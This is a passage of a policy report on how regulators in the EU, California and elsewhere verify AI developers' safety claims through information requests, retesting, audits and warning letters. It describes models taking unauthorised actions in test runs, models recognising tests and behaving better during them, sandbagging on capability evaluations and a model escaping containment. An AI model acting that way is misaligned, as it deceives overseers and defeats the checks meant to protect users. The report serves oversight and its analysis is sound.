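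The EU began with a reporting channel and added legal protection later. The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025 (Mondaq, *EU AI Office launches Whistleblower Tool to report AI Act breaches*). The tool accepts reports from a wider group than SB 53 protects, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Those questions are important for technical claims because an official who receives an unfamiliar test log will probably need to ask what it means.

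When the Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it warned that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach had no legal protection against retaliation. It said the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is unlikely to help an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses her. She would have to rely on SB 53, which protects disclosures to California's Attorney General and federal authorities but does not list the AI Office as a recipient.

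Whistleblowers can't report errors that nobody inside the company has noticed, such as a bug in the scoring program that no engineer has found. A regulator also can't count on whistleblowers, because it can't control whether or when an employee comes forward.

### Information requests under Article 91

A compulsory request gives a regulator evidence that outsiders lack. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation it had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, including its test results, and for any further information needed to assess whether it complied with the EU AI Act. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may choose to invite the provider to a structured dialogue.

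The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for any errors.

How much the Commission learns depends heavily on what it asks for. If it asked the developer in the running example to confirm the 1% figure, the developer could run the same faulty program again and honestly confirm it. The Commission would learn more by asking for the record of every test run, including the excluded ones, along with the scoring program and any internal report of a fault in it. Its staff could then count the unauthorised actions themselves.

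The request also gives the regulator a second chance to catch a lie, because a developer that knows the true rate is 3% must either reveal it or make another false statement. If it lies in answer to a formal request, it cannot argue that the penalty for incorrect information does not apply, as it might for a Model Report sent under the voluntary code.

It is less clear what happens if a provider ignores the letter. The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law, which lets a company decline to answer a simple request but requires it to answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the same distinction for AI systems under Article 75 of the AI Act. A provider need not answer a simple request, but if it does, the Commission can fine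 it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission asks by decision, it can also fine the provider for an incomplete reply.

Article 91, which governs models, contains no such distinction. It requires the provider to answer, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen also said before August that requests would become mandatory when the AI Office gained its full powers. The better reading is therefore that a model provider must answer even a request with "simple" in its title. But a provider that stayed silent could argue that the Commission chose a word that normally means an answer is optional, and no court has settled the question.

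### From a request to formal proceedings

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers before it starts formal proceedings, which can lead to a fine, so a request for information does not in itself open a case. After opening proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can also see evidence from the Commission's file. The Commission then either adopts a decision or closes the case.

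Two of the rules matter especially for false disclosures. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Each information request also restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine. Suppose that a developer sent a false Model Report in March 2027 and did nothing further wrong. The Commission would have until March 2032 to fine it. A request in March 2031 would extend the deadline to March 2036, but further requests could not extend it beyond March 2037, leaving aside time spent in court.

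For repeated conduct, the five-year time limit on penalties starts only when the conduct stops. If a developer put the same error into three successive Model Reports, the limit for the first would probably not start before the developer sent the third.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so the letters probably went out earlier.

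One of the two sets of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, as Mondaq explains. These requests were for the summaries and an account of how the companies complied with copyright law. The Commission did not name the recipients, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The AI Office could identify these companies by noticing that a public document was missing, without having to find an error in one.

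The other set, on safety, went to developers of the most advanced models. The AI Office asked how they protected models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitored models after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The answers will let officials check several claims that developers commonly make in system cards. For instance, a developer that claimed to have acted on an evaluator's advice would now have to explain what it changed.

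The AI Office then paid closer attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report from October that both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents about their summer incidents, and that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had answered the initial requests, and that the Office had sent them more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe and which models were responsible. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests in all and had their replies by 24 November, and that it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

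In early December 2026, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that time, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company or found that either had broken the AI Act.

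Even if proceedings begin, they may not be about inaccurate documents. Bloomberg's sources described a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development and use of their models. The companies can reply that a duty for providers of models on the market does not cover every experiment on an unreleased model.

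If the companies are right in this dispute, the Commission might be unable to punish poor containment in a test, but it might still punish a false answer about that test, because Article 101 treats a misleading reply as a separate violation. A company would then have to argue that the Commission had no right to ask the question.

Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández. They would have to check long technical answers from every leading developer, and some developers employ far more than 40 people to write those answers.

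### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In the United States, the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. It is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, started the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV Profit, *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

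On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena, which it can ask a federal court to enforce. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but their contents are known only from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. The source said the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives.

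The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception case. If it obtains both the advertisements and the incident records, it can compare what a company told its customers with what happened. California's Attorney General has also served subpoenas on OpenAI.

The FTC also plans to send demands to third parties, and NDTV Profit reports that the agency is expected to examine METR. METR tests models for several developers, so it may have records that would confirm or contradict what they published. The FTC has not explained its interest, so METR could be a source of evidence, a subject of the investigation or both. The FTC can ask an evaluator for its own copy of the results, which makes it harder for a developer to withhold unfavourable results, whereas Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider of a model.

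By October, the FTC had not said whether it believed any company had broken the law, and it can close an investigation without bringing a case. Its demands show what it wants to know about OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are not evidence that either company published a false safety claim.

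## Testing models and auditing developers to check published claims

A regulator that requests information from a developer gets the developer's own account of its tests, which may repeat the original error. To catch it, someone other than the developer has to test the model, review the test records or inspect the company.

### Matching the check to the claim

An outsider can check a test score, such as the 1% in the running example, by running the test again and counting.

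To check a safeguard such as a filter, a regulator needs people who attack it and look for wordings that get through, because repeating the developer's test could miss them. Suppose a developer claims that its filters block 99.5% of requests for help with growing a dangerous virus. A regulator that sent the same requests would probably get the same figure, but a criminal whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of getting through at least once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing safeguards under strong adversarial pressure. It also recommends testing versions of the model without safeguards, to learn how much damage it could do if the safeguards failed.

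To check a claim that a model is protected against theft, an inspector has to see who can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and try to break into the systems that store them. Asking the model questions can't verify such a claim. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave its training servers exposed. An inspector who looked only at the public service would miss this.

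Auditors need internal records to check claims about governance. If a developer promised not to release a model until an outside team had tested its safeguards, an auditor can compare the date of the team's report with the date of the release decision. Interviews also help, because employees may not follow the written procedure.

Claims about training data are hard to check by testing the model alone. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. A researcher who fails to extract a book from a model therefore hasn't shown that the developer left it out of the training data. Questioning the model also can't reveal whether people agreed to the use of their data. The regulator needs the dataset and the contracts, or a tip from somebody who supplied the data.

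A developer might forecast that a model will have little effect on the speed of the company's research over the next year. An auditor can check what evidence the developer had and whether its researchers believed the forecast, but no test can show at publication that the forecast is right. A forecast that turns out wrong isn't necessarily misleading. Claims about how a company currently uses its models internally are already true or false, but outsiders usually can't see the models or the work. To check these claims, an auditor would need usage logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power.

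### Repeating a published test

Many model cards contain too little information for anyone to repeat the tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all the models had a card, and 75% had fields specifically about safety. But developers often relied on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested it. The EU and Californian rules on severe risks mainly concern larger models, so these cards show what developers write when the law requires little of them.

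To repeat the test in the running example, a regulator would need the exact version of the model, the tasks, the tools available to the model and the instructions it received before each task. It would also need to know how the developer scored the runs and which runs it left out. Suppose the developer had instructed the model to ask permission before opening any server. A regulator that didn't know about this instruction might measure 3% where the developer had measured 1%. Both figures would be right, but the developer's would mislead customers who use the model without the instruction.

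Developers also change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance because the developer relaxed a filter or gave the model a new tool. If a regulator tests a model in September and the result differs from the one in a card published in March, the developer can answer that the model has changed. SB 53's five-year record-keeping rule covers the developer's documents but not the old model. A regulator that suspects an error should therefore quickly ask the developer to preserve the model and the test.

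The same runs can produce different results under different scoring rules. OpenAI counted a simulated cyberattack as solved if GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. Under that rule, a model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would have an 81% chance of solving the attack. A developer could honestly report either 10% or 81%, but a reader who mistook one for the other would badly misjudge the model.

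METR ran into this problem in 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR gave three figures because the result depended on the scoring rule, and it did not consider its measurements robust. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks properly, fails 30, and gets the right result in the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the test. A tester could reasonably count those 20 as successes, for a success rate of 70%, count them as failures, for 50%, or leave them out, for 62.5%.

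A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer disclosed its scoring rule and when it chose that rule. A developer that tried several rules and published the most flattering result has misled its readers more seriously than one that fixed an odd rule in advance. Developers could write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors and as scientists do when they preregister a study.

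### How much 300 runs can show

A regulator that repeats the workplace test 300 times with the right model, instructions and tools should expect about three unauthorised actions if the true rate is 1% and about nine if it is 3%. The count will vary by chance, so the regulator should decide beforehand how many would make it doubt the system card, for example seven.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the regulator will still see seven or more unauthorised actions about 3% of the time and suspect a developer whose figure was correct. If the true rate is 3%, it will see seven or more about 80% of the time and miss the error the other 20%. Lowering the limit to five would reduce missed errors to about 5%, but the regulator would then wrongly suspect the accurate developer 18% of the time. The only way to reduce both risks is to run more tests. With 1,000 tests and a limit of 18, each kind of mistake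 would happen less than 2% of the time.

A regulator that checks many claims will have some false alarms even with a sensible limit. If it ran the 300-run test on 30 models that all had a true rate of 1%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would reach the limit of seven. After one bad result, the regulator should therefore repeat the test or ask for the developer's records before accusing anyone publicly.

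The developer in the example published the 1% figure on the cards for three models. If the figure were right each time, the chance that two or more of the models would reach the limit of seven is about 0.3%. If the true rate were 3% each time, the chance that all three would stay below the limit is under 1%. So a regulator that tests all three models is much less likely to accuse an accurate developer, or to clear an inaccurate one, than a regulator that tests only one. But if the regulator makes the same mistake in all three tests, such as leaving out an instruction, the extra tests won't help.

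If the regulator sees no unauthorised actions in 300 runs, it can rule out only rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce the same result about 5% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, the regulator would need about 3,000 runs with no unauthorised actions.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the regulator ran 30 tasks ten times each, one badly worded task could produce ten unauthorised actions and make an accurate developer look dishonest. Using 300 different tasks would be better, though writing them takes longer.

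If the regulator can get the developer's original test records, it can learn more from the same number of runs. Its staff could judge 300 randomly chosen runs themselves and compare their judgements with the scoring program's. In the example, the program missed two thirds of the unauthorised actions, so it misjudged 2% of all runs. The staff should find about six mistakes, with only about a 0.2% chance of finding none. They would also see which actions the program overlooked, and the developer could no longer object that the regulator had tested a different version.

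This method works only if the records are complete. A developer that removed unfavourable runs could hand over the rest, and the readers would find nothing wrong with them. The regulator should compare the number of reported runs with the computing records, which may show that the developer ran more tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Rerunning a test can't expose an error if the model behaves differently during tests. A simulated office may contain clues, such as an invented company name or a forbidden server in an unusually obvious place. If the model detects these clues and behaves more carefully, the developer and the regulator could both measure a 1% failure rate while customers experience 3%.

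In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model may similarly learn to recognise tests, but through training and without anyone intending it. The developer may know no more about this than the regulator does.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors access to the model's internal workings to investigate this. They also recommend that auditors keep their tests secret and that developers promise not to train models on them. An auditor can add distinctive text to a test and later check whether a model has learned it, which would suggest that the test leaked into the training data. These precautions help most against models that have seen the test before, and less against a model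 that can tell that a new scenario is artificial.

If customers' records show many more unauthorised actions than the test did, the model may have recognised that it was being tested, although the gap could also arise because customers set harder tasks.

The developer could argue in its legal defence that its statement was true, because the model took unauthorised actions in only 1% of test runs. This argument is good if the developer had checked whether the model recognised the test and found no sign that it did. The argument is much weaker if the developer's researchers had noticed that the model recognised the test and the developer still presented the result as a guide to behaviour at work.

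### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself if the information the Commission obtained by request is not enough to assess whether the provider complied with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out evaluations.

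The Commission can demand access to a model through an API, the interface other software uses to interact with it, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The demand must meet much the same formal requirements as an information request and also give reasons. The AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue beforehand, this time about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

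Access through an API would be enough to repeat the 1% test. The Office would need deeper access to see how the model behaves without safeguards or to look for signs that it recognises tests. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 is broad enough to support a demand for model weights or versions without safeguards, though the article mentions neither. A provider might object that the Commission could use a less intrusive method, so the Commission should explain why API access would not be enough.

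The power covers only the model, not the rest of the company. To find out who approved a release or why the developer left out certain runs, the Commission still has to use an information request. In the running example, it would sensibly ask for the test records first. If they were missing or contradictory, it would have a strong argument that it needed an evaluation.

By early December 2026, the European Commission had apparently not used its power under Article 92 of the EU AI Act to evaluate OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no similar power. He can test a released model as any customer can, and if he sues, he can ask the court to order more access.

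### Four levels of audit

A regulator can also rely on auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent organisations check developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance, based on how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in greater demand for audits.

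| Level | Length | Access | What an auditor could find | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
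| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of test logs; internal decisions; staff interviews; the model without safeguards | Careless testing; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas she didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Model weights; training data; any system or decision; relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
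| 4: very high | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. The large developers covered by the law each have annual revenue above $500 million, so even a $1 million audit would cost one of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The time required from its security and research staff may be a larger burden.

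In the running example, an auditor at the first level could run her own tests and might discover that the 1% figure was too low, but she probably couldn't find out why. At the second level, she would repeat some of the developer's tests and see samples of its logs, which should be enough to find a faulty scoring program and might reveal missing runs. If the developer had falsified the logs, she might need third-level access to material such as internal messages and complete computing records.

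The authors recommend the first level for leading developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment one of the earliest audits at the first level. In January 2026, they thought the second level could be ready by mid-year with enough investment, while the third was at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

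The table reflects the authors' judgement about what auditors could find, based partly on experience in finance, aviation and other industries. Nobody has yet planted errors in a developer's records to measure how many an auditor would find at each level. Until somebody does, a regulator should treat a clean report as evidence, not proof, that the developer's claims are true.

An auditor may also assess one model correctly but misjudge the company, because developers run many versions of their models at once, including research models with more freedom than the public product. An auditor who checks only the best-known product could give it a good report and miss a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

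Developers have good reasons to limit access, because a stolen model or a leaked test for biological weapons could do serious harm. The auditor can work on the developer's premises or in an isolated computer system, under a confidentiality agreement. The developer shouldn't be able to watch or influence her tests, since it could then prepare its models for them. If it refuses access without a good reason, one proposal is that she should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence.

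### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that pays its auditor can reward a favourable report by hiring the auditor again. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A contract can bar payment that depends on the result, but the auditor may still worry about losing future work or access to the models.

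One proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, separate auditing from consulting, and limit how much an audit firm earns from any one client. In other fields the limit is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialised firm might exceed that limit with its second or third contract, so the proposal suggests it may need to be higher for AI.

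At the third level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. A regulator could, for example, collect a levy from all large developers and assign auditors itself. This would prevent companies from picking lenient auditors, but the regulator would have to choose competent ones. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body that inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the body that the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

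### What Illinois and California require

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditor access, record-keeping and the publication of results. According to *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state. Rivals and researchers could then compare the auditor's conclusions with the system card.

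Before the governor signed Illinois SB 315, the law firm Akerman wrote that California and New York had no clear way to verify whether developers followed their own frameworks, and that the Illinois audits were meant to provide one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting risk management to showing that it works in practice. That description may be too generous, because a developer can fully follow its framework even if the framework is weak.

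In the running example, the audit's result would depend on what the framework requires. If the developer promised to check its scoring programs by hand before publishing results, the auditor would ask for evidence of the check and find none. If it promised only to test models for unauthorised actions, the auditor could report that the developer had kept its promise, even though the figure was wrong. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks will therefore limit auditors as well as regulators. Seven of the 12 companies they assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, so some developers may have little experience of anyone checking their safety decisions.

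California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it the nation's first framework for independent safety assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical expertise, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as material misrepresentations in its audit reports.

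A developer might voluntarily hire one of these organisations to protect itself in court. Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, although it doesn't decide the case.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the same agency before selling or carrying out such an audit, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the company a signed report that covers the results and their basis, any shortcomings, and whether the company followed its internal safety rules. She must also explain what she couldn't assess and which evidence she didn't receive. If she reports no missing test runs, a reader can then tell whether she saw the logs.

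AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the Attorney General. The Attorney General would have to ask for it, and a company that expects such a request may be less willing to commission a thorough audit. The auditor must keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years, so they should still exist if the Attorney General investigates a series of false system cards much later.

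Both laws allow the audited company to pay the auditor. SB 813 permits fees at reasonable market rates if they don't depend on the result, and under AB 1405 reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest. The auditor may not evaluate her own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. A firm may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, worked for the company with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove her from the register after giving her a chance to respond, and can refer her to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their own professional standards.

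### Too few qualified auditors

These rules may be hard to meet because few people can do the work. An auditor may need to understand AI testing, computer security and biological weapons, and many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on a narrow technical part of an audit while somebody else leads it. AB 1405 would forbid even that if the employee had been materially involved in the subject within the previous year.

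The EU also has difficulty finding qualified evaluators. Signatories of the code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, but the code exempts signatories that search and can't find any. The AI Office has to staff its own evaluations from a small safety team or hire experts whom developers may also want.

Illinois will create demand for audits from every large developer at once in 2028. Organisations that already test models have the most relevant experience, but some of them may have helped developers design the tests. Under California's rule against auditing one's own work, an organisation that designed the workplace test in the running example couldn't audit the 1% figure it produced.

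## Private warnings and the choice to escalate

Once a regulator has good evidence that a published figure is wrong, it has to decide whether to warn the developer privately or go straight to a fine or a lawsuit. A fine or a lawsuit could take years. A warning letter takes a few days to write, and a developer that made an honest mistake may correct the figure within weeks.

### The enforcement pyramid

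The best-known guide to this choice is the enforcement pyramid, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite popularised in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite's example in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* has persuasion at the wide base, because he expected most cases to end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. The steps can differ between industries. Neither California nor the EU licenses AI developers, so the top of the pyramid would be a large fine or, in Europe, an order to withdraw a model.

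Braithwaite argued that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that a regulator that punishes them before trying persuasion loses their goodwill. Companies then look for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors chase small, visible violations while larger problems continue. Punishment also takes up time in court that inspectors could spend inspecting. He thought persuasion especially important where technology changes too fast for detailed rules, as it does in AI testing.

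The regulator moves up a step when the company stops cooperating. The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar rule, called tit-for-tat, by modelling enforcement as a game between a company that wants low costs and a regulator that wants compliance. Under this rule, the regulator holds back while the company cooperates, punishes it if it cheats and forgives it once it complies again. A developer may therefore receive only a letter for a serious error it promptly corrects, but end up in court for a smaller one it refuses to correct.

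Persuasion depends on what the company expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose correcting a system card would cost a developer $200,000 in new tests and lost sales, and the fine for refusing is $1 million. A developer that cares only about money will correct the card if it puts the chance of a fine above 20%. A much harsher penalty could work less well. If the regulator can only ban the model, the developer may see almost no chance of a ban over one wrong figure and ignore the warning. Braithwaite therefore wanted regulators to have several sanctions of increasing severity.

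He also suggested that the regulators with the most drastic powers might be best able to regulate gently. He and his colleagues had classified 96 Australian agencies and found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, including a tribunal that could shut down a broadcaster. The tribunal is an awkward example, because he also warned that taking a television station off the air is usually too drastic to be a credible threat. He acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved better results, and he left open how much a regulator can achieve by bluffing.

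### Objections to starting gently

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that a regulator dealing with a potential catastrophe may need to go straight to the upper steps of the pyramid rather than escalate gradually. Some AI safety disclosures concern biological weapons. If a false test result led a developer to release a model without a promised safeguard, the regulator should not spend a month sending warning letters while criminals can use the model. A defender of the pyramid can accept this, because a regulator can start at a higher step when the danger requires it.

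A developer can also exploit a regulator that always starts with a warning. If the first violation carries no fine, the developer has little financial reason to check its figures before publishing them. The regulator can reduce this problem by recording its warnings and going beyond a warning when a developer repeats the same violation.

Tit-for-tat also requires the regulator to know whether the company is cooperating. A factory inspector can return to see whether the owner has repaired a machine. But an AI developer can respond to a warning with a new failure rate that is also wrong, and the regulator may need months of testing to find out. The regulator should therefore ask for the test records along with the corrected figure.

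The evidence for the theory is mixed. On his web page *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists studies he considers evidence for it, including one on corporate disclosure rules, but he chose the studies himself. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research showing that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, but that it succeeds less often when a violent wing accompanies it. A more extreme threat therefore doesn't always make persuasion work better, though a fine differs so much from an armed uprising that the finding is weak evidence about developers.

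### What a useful warning contains

A private warning should quote the disputed passage exactly, so that the developer cannot respond by rewording a different sentence. It should also name the rule at issue and give enough evidence for the developer's engineers to look for the fault. For the first error in the running example, California's Attorney General could write:

> Your system card states that the model took unauthorised actions in at most 1% of test runs. We believe this is materially false and violates SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. We ran your test 1,000 times on the released model, with the instructions and tools you describe, and counted 31 unauthorised actions. A true rate of 1% would produce about 10. Please preserve the model, the scoring program and the records of all test runs, including any you excluded. If your framework requires extra monitoring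 at a rate of 3%, start it now. Within 30 days, publish a corrected card that gives the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. Check every other document that relies on the same scoring program, including your Model Report to the AI Office. If you dispute our result, send us your test records and your reasons by the same date. This letter is not a formal finding that you broke the law, and we will not publish it before the deadline. We will keep it on file and, if the same fault affects a later card, may use it to show that you knew about the fault.

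The request for a reason matters because a developer could otherwise change the reported figure from 1% to 3% and leave the faulty program in place for the next model. Thirty days should be enough to rescore existing records. If the developer has to build a new test, the regulator could accept a public note that the figure is under review and set a later date for the final result.

Developers will probably object most to the last paragraph. They have had no hearing on the first error, so it would be unfair to treat the letter as proof that they broke the law. But it does prove that they received notice, which would weaken a good-faith defence if they repeated the figure. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made a similar distinction when it used private warnings. It did not rely on an earlier warning to prove a later breach, but it could increase the fine because of the warning if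 the breach was similar.

### Warnings and cure periods in AI laws

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires a regulator to send such a letter. The closest equivalent is the structured dialogue that the AI Office can hold before it demands information or model access. But the Act does not require the Office to identify a suspected breach or set a deadline for correcting it, and a provider that corrects an error during the dialogue can still be fined. The Office could use the dialogue to deliver a warning, or only to ask how the provider runs its tests.

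Before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, Mätzler found the AI Office's supervision of the providers he represents "very cooperative". The Commission could not yet fine them, so his experience is weak evidence of how persuasion works when a fine is possible.

SB 53's penalty section has no warning stage or cure period, a fixed time in which a company can correct a violation and avoid a penalty. The Attorney General can sue over a false system card even if the developer has already corrected it. The section doesn't prevent him from sending a warning first, and he can skip the warning if he has evidence of a lie. The drawback is that an honest developer faces uncertainty, because its correction might help the Attorney General prove the original violation. He could encourage quick corrections by announcing in advance how much credit he will give for them.

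Texas does have a mandatory cure period. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, the state's Attorney General must notify a company of a violation and wait 60 days before suing. He can't sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, sends him a written statement with supporting documents, and confirms that it has changed its internal policies as necessary to prevent another violation. The Act mainly prohibits harmful uses of AI, such as building systems to encourage suicide, and does not require frontier developers to publish system cards. Its cure period therefore wouldn't apply to the running example, though other states could copy it.

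If California copied it, the developer could receive a separate 60-day period for each of its three cards. Its promise to prevent further violations would look less credible each time, but it would still have time to avoid a penalty after each error. A cure period works better for a missing document than for a false one. Once a developer publishes a missing report, readers have what they need. But a customer who relied on the 1% figure may already have given the model access to its servers, and a correction 60 days later cannot undo what the model did there.

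### Warnings about missing clinical-trial results

American rules on clinical trials provide some of the best evidence on how companies respond to warnings about mandatory disclosures. Companies and researchers generally have to submit the results of certain trials to a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of each trial's main completion date. If results seem to be missing, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a preliminary letter, called a Pre-Notice, and asks the recipient to address the problem within 30 days. If the FDA then concludes the recipient broke the rules, it issues a public Notice of Noncompliance and allows another 30 days before it considers a fine.

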